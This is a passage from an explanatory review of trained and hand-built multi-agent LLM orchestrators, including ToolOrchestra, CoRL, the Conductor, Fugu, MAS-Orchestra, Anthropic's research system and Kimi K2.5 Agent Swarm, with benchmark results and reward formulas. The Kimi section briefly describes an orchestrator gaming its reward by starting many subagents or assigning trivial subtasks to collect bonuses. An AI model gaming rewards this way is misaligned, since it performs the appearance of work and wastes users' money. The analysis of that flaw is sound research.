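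The orchestrator scored lower when it chose a model for each subtask (72.1%, at $0.70 per question) than when it used Gemini 3 Flash alone (80.0%). Another model then rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, using records of past runs and their costs. This raised the score to 75.2% and cut the cost to $0.57.

Fine-tuning the orchestrator helped more. Ruan and colleagues first used a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the orchestrator, kept Gemini 3 Flash for the subagents, and scored 57.0% on GAIA. After they trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 2,000 example runs collected with Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose by 11.5 points to 68.5%, still well below the untrained Gemini orchestrator's 80.0%. The trained model also made 56% more attempts, and the cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than better delegation. Imitation is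 the simplest way to train an orchestrator. Other developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the orchestrator for successful outcomes.

### EvoMAS: changing the workflow during the task

Two systems share the name EvoMAS. One is the evolutionary search method, which chooses a team in advance. The other, from *EvoMAS: Learning Execution-Time Workflows for Multi-Agent Systems*, builds a new workflow at each stage of a task.

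This second EvoMAS keeps a written record of the current subtask, the results so far and any problems. A planner chooses the next subtask, and an evaluator checks whether the last one succeeded. A small neural network then reads the record and picks agents from a fixed pool of seven to fill up to three layers, much as MaAS picks operators. The network learns only from whether the final answer was right.

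One GAIA question asks how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the shortest distance between the Earth and the Moon at his marathon pace. EvoMAS used one workflow to find his pace, another to find the distance and a third to calculate the time.

With GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o as base models, EvoMAS scored 66.7% on GAIA Level 1, 42.9% on Level 2 and 60% on HLE. MaAS scored 22.2%, 7.1% and 50%. These figures need a lot of caution because the HLE test had only ten questions, and the GAIA percentages imply only nine at Level 1 and fourteen at Level 2. GPT-4o alone scored 30% on the same ten HLE questions but 2.7% on the full benchmark, so the sample was not typical.

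A separate test gives clearer evidence that the written record helps, because scores rose on both GAIA and HLE when the record was added to a fixed workflow. But part of EvoMAS's lead may come from its agents' abilities. A smaller pool without the web-browsing, self-refining and multiple-answer agents averaged 45% over the four test sets, compared with 65% for the full pool.

### Fitting the team to the base model

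A large model may need only one call to answer a question that requires a team of small models. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how well the base model would do alone before choosing the team. All the agents run on the same model and differ only in their roles.

Each new base model first answers 48 test questions, twelve in each of four areas: code, quantitative reasoning, basic maths and general knowledge. Its right and wrong answers, ordered from easy to hard questions within each area, form a profile of the model. A neural network uses this profile and the wording of the current question to score how much each role should take part and to select which agents should exchange messages.

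Training pushes the average role score towards 1 − y, where y is the model's success rate on a training question when working alone. A question that the model solves 90% of the time gets a target of 0.1, and one that it solves 20% of the time gets 0.8. Training also penalizes messages between agents more heavily on questions that the model usually gets right.

Using GPT-4o, the system averaged 93.8% over six mostly easy benchmarks. G-Designer, which generates a message pattern for each question without such a profile, scored 90.1%, and a single call scored 80.8%. On 153 MMLU questions with three strong models, the system averaged 90.0% and used 36% fewer tokens than G-Designer, which scored 87.2%. With three weaker models, the system scored 78.7% and G-Designer 74.1%. The accuracy gaps on MMLU are small for so few questions, so the token saving is the more reliable result.

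The profile accounted for much of the reduction in token use. In a test on three of the benchmarks, removing it raised the tokens per question from about 2,400 to 6,000 and lowered the average score by three points. Profiling a strong model took about 40,000 tokens, which the savings offset after about 28 questions.

### What can go wrong

Difficulty is hard to judge from the wording of a question. "Is 1,000,036,000,099 prime?" looks like school arithmetic, but its smallest prime factor is 1,000,003. A controller that chose to answer directly and stop would do little better than guess, while a few lines of code would settle the question. Wang and colleagues found that even with a profile of the base model, predicted success rates on new questions were off by 0.23 on average. An error of that size could make a question the model solves 90% of the time look like one it solves 67% of the time.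 Their system uses the network's internal representation rather than the predicted rate, but both come from the same training.

A model that invents roles can also create the same role under several names. A "researcher", a "fact finder" and an "information analyst" may all run the same searches, which triples the work, and their agreement is weak evidence if they share a base model. An audit of automatically generated teams found redundant roles. DyLAN's ranking might not remove them, because it scores how much each agent contributes, not whether the contribution is new. It could keep two near-identical strong agents and drop a weaker one that takes a different approach.

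Planning can use more computation and money than a question requires. MAS-Zero can return the answer from a single chain-of-thought call, but only after it has run all four simple methods and five designs. AOrchestra took ten attempts and $5.93 to correctly answer one GAIA question from Level 1, the easiest level.

Yue and colleagues recommend using only as much freedom as the tasks require. They suggest selection for tasks that differ mainly in difficulty and generation for tasks that need different steps. They recommend editing during the run only when early results change what should happen next, with limits on tokens, tool calls and time, and a check for repetition.

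## Training a model to assign work to other models

Training by imitation limits an orchestrator to the kinds of delegation in its examples. Reinforcement learning instead needs only tasks whose results a program can score. The orchestrator attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the decisions from its more successful runs. The orchestrator can be far smaller than the models it directs, so the training itself takes fairly little compute.

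### Learning from whole runs

In most designs, the orchestrator receives the task, a list of the tools and models it may use, and every reply so far. It can write out its reasoning, call a tool or model, or submit a final answer. Developers may restrict these choices. One prompt in *DynaFlow* (2026) has the main model decide, before it starts on the problem, whether to answer directly or launch a workflow. A stricter prompt requires a workflow and forbids the main model from working out the answer itself or giving one to the subagents.

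The reward usually comes only at the end of a run, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs the orchestrator several times on the same question and compares each run with the others. For run i with reward rᵢ, in a group of G runs, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four runs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first run has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then raises the probability of everything the orchestrator wrote in the first run and lowers it for the other three, with a limit on how much one update can change. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, the rewards are equal and the group teaches nothing.

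The advantage applies to the whole run, which makes it hard to tell which decision or agent was responsible for the result. The orchestrator may have begun the successful run with a pointless web search, then sent the problem to a strong maths model that solved it. Training would then reinforce the search as much as the choice of model. In a failed run, the orchestrator may have chosen the same model, which then made an arithmetic error, so training would discourage a good choice. These misassigned credits tend to cancel out over many runs, but longer runs and larger teams have more of them.

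The problem gets worse if the other agents are learning too. Many developers therefore train only the orchestrator and leave the other models unchanged. The makers of Kimi K2.5, which directs parallel subagents, did this to avoid unclear credit and unstable training, according to Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*

### ToolOrchestra: accuracy, cost, speed and preferences

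In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Orchestrator-8B, an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters, from the small open model Qwen3-8B. It works in a loop like ReAct's, for up to 50 turns, but some of its tools are other models. Besides web search, document search and a Python interpreter, it can call models that specialize in code or maths and general models such as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B. It is given a description of each model, which another model wrote after seeing that model's work on ten sample tasks. Qwen3-32B, for example, is described as strong in biology and weak in chemical nomenclature.

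The reward for a run is

R = M · P if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

M is a list of measurements of the run: how often the orchestrator called each tool, whether the answer was right, and the cost and time as negative numbers. The training program rescales each measurement so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. P contains the user's weights, also between 0 and 1, and M · P is the weighted sum.

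Suppose three correct runs cost 2, 6 and 10 cents, a wrong run costs 4 cents, and the user gives accuracy and cost a weight of 1 each and everything else 0. The rewards are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. Training makes the 10-cent run slightly less likely, even though its answer was right, because the other correct runs cost less.

In one preference example, an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two open models, and 0 for web search and two OpenAI models. These weights express the preference crudely. Taken literally, the formula rewards ten local searches more than two, even if two would do, and it doesn't penalize web searches.

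Su and colleagues trained the orchestrator on general reasoning questions and about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten fields, including medicine and railways. For each field, a model generated a database, functions for using it, and tasks with known correct actions. The available tools and their prices varied from task to task, so the orchestrator couldn't rely on the same tool every time.

The table shows scores on the text-only questions of HLE. Costs are averages over HLE and Frames.

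| Model in charge | Could it call other models? | HLE | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | No | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Yes | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6% | 52.5 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |

In the headline comparison, Orchestrator-8B scored 37.1% against 35.1% for GPT-5, at about 30% of the cost. But Orchestrator-8B could call other models, including GPT-5, which it called an average of 1.6 times per task across three benchmarks. The result therefore shows that a system including GPT-5 slightly outscored GPT-5 with only search, code and similar basic tools, not that a small model beat GPT-5 unaided. The two-point lead is also too small to be statistically significant on roughly 2,150 text-only questions, so the lower cost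 is the stronger result.

Across the three Qwen3-8B systems, access to larger models raised the HLE score from 4.7% to 30.6%, and training added another 6.5 points. Training also cut the cost by two-thirds, mainly because the untrained model called GPT-5 six times per task. When Su and colleagues replaced the available models with a set that excluded GPT-5 and that the trained orchestrator hadn't seen in training, it still beat every other orchestrator they tried. But its HLE score fell to 22.0%, so its accuracy depends heavily on which models it can call.

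As an orchestrator, GPT-5 mostly delegated to the weaker GPT-5-mini and scored 21.2%, below the 23.4% it scored alone without tools. Better instructions might have prevented this, so beating GPT-5 in that role is weak evidence for the training method.

### CoRL: training under a budget

In ToolOrchestra, every cent saved raises the reward for a correct run, provided cost has any weight in the reward. *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System* (Jin, Collins et al., 2025) presents CoRL, which uses a spending limit instead. The reward is the answer's accuracy if the run costs no more than a budget B, and zero otherwise. During training, each prompt specifies a low, medium or high budget, which sets B. A user can then choose the budget level for each question.

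The controller has 7 billion parameters and can answer alone or consult OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano. Only the controller is trained, and its updates ignore text written by the other models. The table gives the results and total cost for each of two maths tests.

| System | MATH-500 | Cost | AIME 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 87.2% | $3.58 | 37.1% | $0.79 |
| o3 alone | 93.8% | $5.64 | 84.2% | $2.05 |
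| CoRL, low budget | 90.0% | $4.65 | 72.5% | $1.98 |
| CoRL, medium budget | 94.0% | $6.25 | 79.2% | $2.33 |
| CoRL, high budget | 95.8% | $5.87 | 86.7% | $2.40 |

The high-budget mode scored slightly above o3 on both tests, for a little more money. The low- and medium-budget modes look less useful. On AIME 2025, the low-budget mode saved only 3% compared with o3 and scored nearly 12 points less. The medium mode cost more than o3 and scored lower, and on MATH-500 it also cost more than the high-budget mode. The all-or-nothing limit may be part of the reason, because a correct run that uses a tenth of the budget gets no more reward than one that uses all of it.

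### The Conductor: plans in plain language

ToolOrchestra and CoRL choose each step after reading the last reply, whereas the Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes a complete plan before any other model starts. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained it from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The Conductor can direct seven other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models, in plans of up to five steps.

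The Conductor writes three lists: the workers, their subtasks, and the earlier replies each worker may read. One programming question asks for the number of "complete" stretches of an array, meaning stretches that contain every distinct value in the whole array. The plan was:

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier replies it can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient way to count the stretches | None |
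| 2 | Model 0 | Write it in Python | All |

The third list sets the topology by specifying which workers can read earlier replies. If none can, they all work independently. If only the last one can, it compares or combines the others' answers. The prompt identifies the workers by number so that the Conductor must learn their strengths from results rather than rely on their reputations.

A plan gets a reward of 0 if the program can't read it, 0.5 if it is readable but its final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Because a readable plan with a wrong answer still gets more than an unreadable one, training can teach the format even on questions that no plan solves. Four runs with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would have advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

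Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems in maths, code, general knowledge and reasoning. In each of 200 training rounds, they ran 64 plans for each of four questions, for a total of 51,200 plans. Training used only two H100 GPUs, not counting the computing for the workers. The finished Conductor averages three calls per plan. At that rate, training would take about 150,000 calls to other models.

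During training, workers could write at most 4,096 tokens and used minimal reasoning. Under the same limits, the finished Conductor averaged 72.4% on four tests related to its training, compared with 64.1% for the best single worker. With full reasoning, the Conductor averaged 80.5% on those tests, only 1.1 points above GPT-5, so much of the benefit disappears when the workers can reason at length. On MMLU, the Conductor scored 93.1% using 735 tokens per question, while self-consistency with five votes from GPT-5 scored 91.3% using 1,376.

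Nielsen and colleagues then changed parts of the system to find out where the gains came from. The next table gives full-reasoning scores. LiveCodeBench has competition-style programming problems, and BigCodeBench tests programs that use many library functions.

| System | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker on each test | 82.9% | 90.8% | 37.5% | 84.8% |
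| Conductor with GPT-5 as every worker | – | 93.3% | 33.5% | 82.6% |
| Untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro as conductor | 70.3% | 93.3% | 35.1% | 87.6% |
| Trained Conductor | 83.9% | 93.3% | 37.9% | 87.5% |

Using GPT-5 as every worker made no difference on AIME, but it removed most of the gain on BigCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, where other models are stronger than GPT-5. The Conductor therefore seems to help mainly by picking the right model for each job, and less through the structure of its plan.

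The benefit of training looks smaller when the Conductor is compared with Gemini, which was not trained to assign work. The Conductor had a large lead on LiveCodeBench, but it had been trained on an older set of that benchmark's questions. On the three tests it had not been trained on, it averaged 72.9% and Gemini averaged 72.0%. Still, matching Gemini with a 7-billion-parameter model makes planning cheaper.

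The wording of the subtasks mattered most for code. When every worker's only instruction was to solve the user's question, the score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3% to 58.6% under the tighter limits. Scores on MATH500, MMLU and the reasoning test each fell by less than a point. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to pick the same workers as the 7-billion-parameter one but wrote worse instructions and scored lower. Programming tasks often come with many constraints and a strict output format, which may explain both results.

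The Conductor can also call itself. After more training, it reads the final answer from its first plan and either accepts it or writes a new plan. On BigCodeBench, it shifted work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini in the second round, and the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, or about three more of the 148 problems. The second round can double the number of worker calls. The AIME score didn't change.

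### Fugu, the commercial successor

Sakana AI launched Fugu in June 2026 as a group of models that customers use as if it were a single model. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions that work differently. The standard Fugu picks one worker for each input and writes no plan. It bases the choice on its internal representation of the input, which is faster than writing text. Sakana AI first trained it on records of how well each worker answered each question. The company then tested many random variations of the orchestrator on complete coding tasks and blended the best ones.

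Fugu Ultra builds on the Conductor, with plans of up to five steps and the same three-level reward. Its workers can also use tools over a long conversation, which led to a problem Sakana AI calls "orchestration collapse". When every worker could see what the first had done, the later ones tended to follow its approach and add little. Now a worker sees another's work within the same plan only if the plan allows it. All workers can still see tool calls from earlier plans, so they avoid repeating them.

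| Benchmark | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Best of the three main workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, without tools | 47.2% | 50.0% | 49.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95.5% | 95.5% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 59.0% | 73.7% | 69.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.2% | 82.1% | 78.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2, recall from long texts | 86.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% (GPT-5.5) |

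Fugu Ultra's lead on HLE is only 0.2 points, well short of the roughly 2.8 points needed for statistical significance. Its lead on SWE-Bench Pro is larger, but Sakana AI used scores reported by the workers' developers where it could, so differences in test conditions may explain some of it. On Terminal-Bench, the standard Fugu also beat its workers by alternating between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 during a task, using Opus at critical points in debugging.

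By December 2026, there were four Fugu models, including one for cybersecurity and a cheaper one called Fugu Max. Sakana AI reports in *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* that version 2.0 of Fugu Ultra had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of them the company's own. That version does not assign work to Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Sakana AI does not disclose which models Fugu selects for a request or how Fugu coordinates them. Customers can see the tokens used and the cost, but not whether a team or a single strong model produced an answer.

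### MAS-Orchestra: the whole team in one decision

In *MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator also writes the whole plan before work starts. Their main argument is that an orchestrator trained to add one agent at a time learns to improve individual steps, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If it produces the entire team in one decision, the reward applies to the whole design. The disadvantage is that the orchestrator can't react if a search fails or a subagent finds something unexpected.

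The orchestrator has two functions, one that creates an agent and one that connects agents. It is given only each agent's name and settings, and a fixed program builds and runs the team. A search agent can therefore contain a long loop without making the orchestrator's plan longer. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares several team designs for each question.

The user also sets the degree of teamwork. At "low", the orchestrator may answer the question itself or create at most one subagent, while at "high" it may create any number. Earlier automatic methods were mostly built on the assumption that a team was worth having, but with this setting the orchestrator can be trained to delegate very little.

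Ke and colleagues built a benchmark called MASBench to find out when a team helps. They can make its tasks harder in five separate ways:

- **Depth** is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.
- **Horizon** is the number of intermediate answers that the system must remember and use later.
- **Breadth** is the largest number of results that feed into a single step.
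- **Parallel** is the number of parts that have nothing to do with each other.
- **Robustness** is the number of parts that contain misleading information, such as a note that gives a false number and claims to correct the real one.

They expected depth to need the least coordination, since one agent can follow a chain of steps alone, and robustness to need the most, because intermediate results have to be checked and corrected. In their experiments, the benefit of a team depended on the structure of the task, on whether the grader looked only at the final answer or also at the steps leading to it, and on the skill of both the orchestrator and the subagents. Using several agents often helped little, even on hard AIME maths problems.

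Ke and colleagues report better results than strong earlier methods on public tests of maths, question answering and search, with more than ten times the efficiency. Much of the efficiency gain is over methods such as MAS-Zero, which test and revise a team for every question, whereas a trained orchestrator does that learning once, in advance.

### Training every agent in the team

Zeng and colleagues studied what happens when the other agents learn as well. In May 2026 they published a comparison of 36 training runs, using small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on maths and code. They trained three kinds of workflow:

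- In the evaluator loop, one agent answers and another sends the answer back until it is satisfied, for up to three attempts on maths.
- In voting, three agents answer and a fourth chooses among their answers or combines them.
- In the orchestrator workflow, one agent writes a plan, three workers propose solutions, and another agent writes the final answer.

Every role received the same reward, based on the final answer. In half the runs, all roles shared one set of trained weights, and in the other half each type of role had its own.

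Training improved every workflow. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model and separate weights, the evaluator loop rose from 28.7% to 57.6% on maths, the orchestrator workflow from 32.1% to 55.5%, and voting from 31.2% to 50.9%. A single agent trained on its own scored 49.9% with one answer, so all three workflows appeared to beat it.

That comparison gives the teams more model calls, so Zeng and colleagues put the agent they had trained alone into every role of each workflow, without training it for teamwork. In the voting and orchestrator workflows, copies of this agent matched or beat agents that had been trained together. Only the evaluator loop with separate weights did better than the copies, on maths at every model size and on code at the two smaller sizes.

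Under the shared reward, a voter with a wrong answer still got credit if the others were right. Zeng and colleagues tried rewarding each voter for its own answer instead, but the voters still ended up worse than the agent trained alone, so unclear credit was only part of the problem. Sharing weights caused another. The training program averaged over the tokens in each output, so a token in a 100-token verdict could count fifty times as much as one in a 5,000-token solution. This gave the deciding role too much influence, and the agents that wrote the solutions learned slowly.

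Zeng and colleagues ran each training setup only once and used the same small base model for every role, which limits how far these results apply. The Conductor and ToolOrchestra can gain by choosing among models with different strengths, which these agent teams could not do.

The evaluator loop also succeeded because it gave the other agent another turn to finish long answers. Each maths answer was limited to 5,120 tokens, and many first attempts ran out of space. The evaluator learned to send these back, and the other agent learned to complete them. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every cut-off answer did about as well as the trained evaluator. Giving the single agent a longer limit closed most of its gap with the loop.

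## Running many subagents in parallel on web research

Web research is a natural test for agent teams because many searches can run in parallel. Anthropic designed one such team by hand, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained another.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the Research feature of its Claude chatbot. A lead agent acts as the orchestrator, and a typical run goes like this:

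1. The lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens, and anything beyond that gets cut off, which could include the plan.
2. It starts three to five subagents at once, each with its own context and written instructions.
3. Each subagent reviews what it has found and what is missing, picks the tool and query most likely to help, reads the result and repeats. It can run three or more tools at the same time.
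4. The subagents send back condensed findings, and the lead agent combines them.

The team also has a subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

Anthropic's example is a request to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A team of agents found the correct answers by dividing the work among subagents, while a single agent failed after slow, one-at-a-time searches. The task is close to ideal for a team because there are dozens of companies and each board can be looked up separately.

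The lead agent has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. For the board question, it might assign a subagent twelve companies, ask for a table of names with links, recommend the companies' own websites, and exclude executives who don't sit on the board. If the limits are vague, two subagents may research the same companies while other companies are missed.

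Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and the subagents distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic dealt with these errors mainly by rewriting the prompts. One published prompt has the lead agent do any quick initial research itself, then start subagents in parallel, typically three, unless the question is straightforward. People had therefore worked out a rule of thumb for the number of subagents by trial and error.

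Human testers also found that the agents kept choosing content farms, which are sites built to rank highly in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding more subagents wouldn't have helped, because they would all have shared the same bias. Anthropic added guidance to the prompts on how to judge sources.

Anthropic also had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

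### How much of the gain was extra computation

A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a blog post, *Anthropic*, that the company's account, which he quotes at length, had ended his scepticism about multi-agent systems.

The 90.2% is presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 40 points to 76, but Anthropic gave the percentage without the two scores. A later Anthropic guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, presents the same figure as the advantage of multi-agent systems in general on complex tasks with several independent directions, but one company's test of one pair of models can't support a claim that broad.

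The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. These figures are averages, not measurements from the internal test, but they make it unlikely that the team and the single agent used similar numbers of tokens in that test. The subagents ran on the cheaper Sonnet model, so the difference in cost was probably smaller than the difference in tokens.

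Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (squared error when predicting from token use) / (squared error when always predicting the average)

An R² of 0.8 means that knowing how many tokens a system used removes four-fifths of the squared error in predicting its score. The team's 90.2% gain came from a different test, so the R² doesn't show how much of that gain was due to tokens. The R² also measures only correlation, and another factor, such as a better base model, could affect both token use and the score. Still, the correlation fits the result on BrowseComp-Plus, where a small model more than doubled its score by reasoning longer and making more searches.

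The best argument for the team is that a single agent may be unable to use as many tokens. A lead agent and four subagents, each with a context window of 200,000 tokens, have a million tokens of context in total. A single agent fills its one window much sooner, however large its token budget. If this is the team's main advantage, a single agent should catch up once it can continue after its window fills. Moonshot AI's tests of Kimi K2.5 compare such an agent with a team.

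### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that teams built on elaborate prompts were unlikely to last and that developers would instead train agents to cooperate. A few months later, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) described a model trained to do this. In its multi-agent mode, Agent Swarm, an orchestrator decides for itself whether to use subagents, how many to start and what each should do.

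The orchestrator can search, browse and run code itself, and it has two tools for delegating work. One creates a subagent with a name and a system prompt that sets its role and limits. The other sends a task to an existing subagent. The orchestrator can send several tasks at once, and each subagent returns a single message when it finishes.

Suppose a user wants the opening year and seating capacity of every opera house in Italy. The orchestrator might create one type of subagent, a "venue researcher", and assign each one a different region. It could create a second type to check figures that disagree, and no person would have written either role in advance.

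Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator, which avoids having to work out how much each agent contributed to a result. The subagents were fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treated their replies as outside information, like search results. To save computation, Kimi Team started with small models as subagents and switched to larger ones later.

The reward for a run has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

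- **r_parallel** rewards starting subagents.
- **r_finish** rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete.
- **r_perf** measures the success and quality of the final result.

The first term addresses what Kimi Team calls "serial collapse". An untrained orchestrator delegates badly, so it may earn more reward at first by working alone. It then stops delegating and never gets enough practice to improve. A reward for starting subagents keeps it delegating.

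That reward is easy to game by starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully. Kimi Team calls this "spurious parallelism", and the second term is meant to discourage it.

To see how the terms work together, suppose each ranges from 0 to 1 and both weights are 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

| Run | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
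| Starts many subagents, none finishes, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Divides the task well, all finish, wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Works alone, right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Divides the task well, all finish, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The third run gets a higher reward than the second even though both answers are wrong, so the orchestrator can learn to divide tasks before it can solve them. But the last two runs show a bias toward teams, since both answers are right and the team still gets a higher reward. Kimi Team therefore reduces both weights to zero during training, after which the reward depends only on the result.

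The second term doesn't fully prevent useless subagents. An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks, though the shrinking weights limit how long it would benefit from this.

The training tasks also encouraged delegation. Kimi Team wrote synthetic prompts that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning that come together late, analyzing long documents, or downloading many files. None of the prompts told the model to work in parallel.

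Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, but one may not have caused the other. Kimi Team's main comparison is between the trained swarm and a single agent, so it combines the effect of the training with the effect of having subagents at all. A clearer test would give the same delegation tools to the model before this training.

### Counting the longest path

Kimi Team limited each run by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when some of it happens at the same time. A run consists of stages. In each one, the orchestrator takes an action, usually a single step, and may start a group of subagents. The next stage can't begin until the slowest of them finishes, so

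critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number subagent i takes. If a stage has no subagents, its second term is zero.

Suppose the orchestrator takes three steps: one to read the question, one to start four subagents and one to write the answer. The subagents take 8, 10, 12 and 20 steps. The run has 3 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 20 = 53 steps in all, but only 3 + 20 = 23 critical steps, because the other three subagents finish while the longest is still running.

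The same work can have very different critical steps depending on how the orchestrator arranges it:

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 53 | 53 |
| Two groups in turn, 8 and 10, then 12 and 20 | 53 | 33 |
| Four branches at once: 8, 10, 12 and 20 | 53 | 23 |
| Four balanced branches: 12, 12, 13 and 13 | 53 | 16 |
| The original four branches, plus a fifth of 20 steps | 73 | 23 |

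The fourth row shows why the measure encourages a good division of labour. Splitting the longest branch helps, while splitting a short one doesn't.

The last row shows the weakness of limiting only critical steps. The fifth subagent adds 20 steps of work but no critical steps, so starting it doesn't count against the limit, even though a user who pays by the token still pays for it. Critical steps measure waiting time, so a training method that also had to keep costs down would need another term, such as the cost measurement in ToolOrchestra's reward.

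### What the swarm scored

Kimi Team tested the swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an internal benchmark. The internal tasks include reading more than 100 documents, downloading large collections of files and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

| System | BrowseComp | WideSearch | Internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, one agent | 60.6% | 72.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, one agent with context management | 74.9% | – | – |
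| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | 78.4% | 79.0% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one agent | 37.0% | 76.2% | 45.8% |

Kimi Team reports a gain of 17.8 points over a single agent on BrowseComp. The single agent scored 60.6%, but it had a context window of 256,000 tokens, and any question on which it exceeded that limit counted as a failure. It may have been close to the answer on some of those questions.

Context management lets the agent continue. The method here, called Discard-all, is very crude and deletes the whole history once it reaches a set length. This raised the BrowseComp score by 14.3 points, about 80% of the swarm's gain, without a team.

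In the same table, context management also raised the single-agent scores of DeepSeek-V3.2, from 51.4% to 67.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 37.0% to 57.8%. Long searches seem to fill the context window often enough that almost any way of continuing helps a lot.

The swarm's remaining lead is 3.5 points, just above the roughly 3.3 points needed for statistical significance between two scores near this level on 1,266 questions. The lead comes from one run of each system, and it is smaller than the gain from a better search engine on BrowseComp-Plus.

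Subagents probably still manage context better than Discard-all, which deletes useful findings along with the rest of the history. In the swarm, the orchestrator keeps the subagents' summaries. Kimi Team describes this as dividing the context rather than cutting it.

One demonstration used 24 hours of video from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, in 32 files totalling 40 gigabytes. The orchestrator had subagents search separate segments for events such as boss fights, then built a web page with a timeline from their reports. No context window could have held that much video in useful detail, although one agent could have worked through the files in turn and kept notes.

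WideSearch is scored by how well an agent fills in the cells of a table, using a measure called F1. Precision P is the share of the agent's entries that are right, and recall R is the share of the required entries that it got right. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a table needs 100 entries and the agent supplies 80, of which 72 are right, then precision is 0.9, recall is 0.72 and F1 is 0.8. The swarm's F1 is roughly the same, so its tables are useful drafts but need checking.

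The swarm gained 6.3 points on WideSearch, whose tasks suit a team better than BrowseComp's. Kimi Team didn't test a single agent with context management on WideSearch, so here too a single agent might have achieved part of the gain. Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, came within 2.8 points of the swarm.

The largest relative gain, from 41.6% to 58.3%, was on the internal benchmark. Kimi Team designed its tasks to reward parallel work, so the result is best read as a measure of what a swarm can do under favourable conditions.

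The swarm's time savings are the stronger result. Kimi Team measured how long each system took to reach a target score on WideSearch. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 units to more than 7, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. The swarm was 3 to 4.5 times as fast, with the largest advantage at the 70% target.

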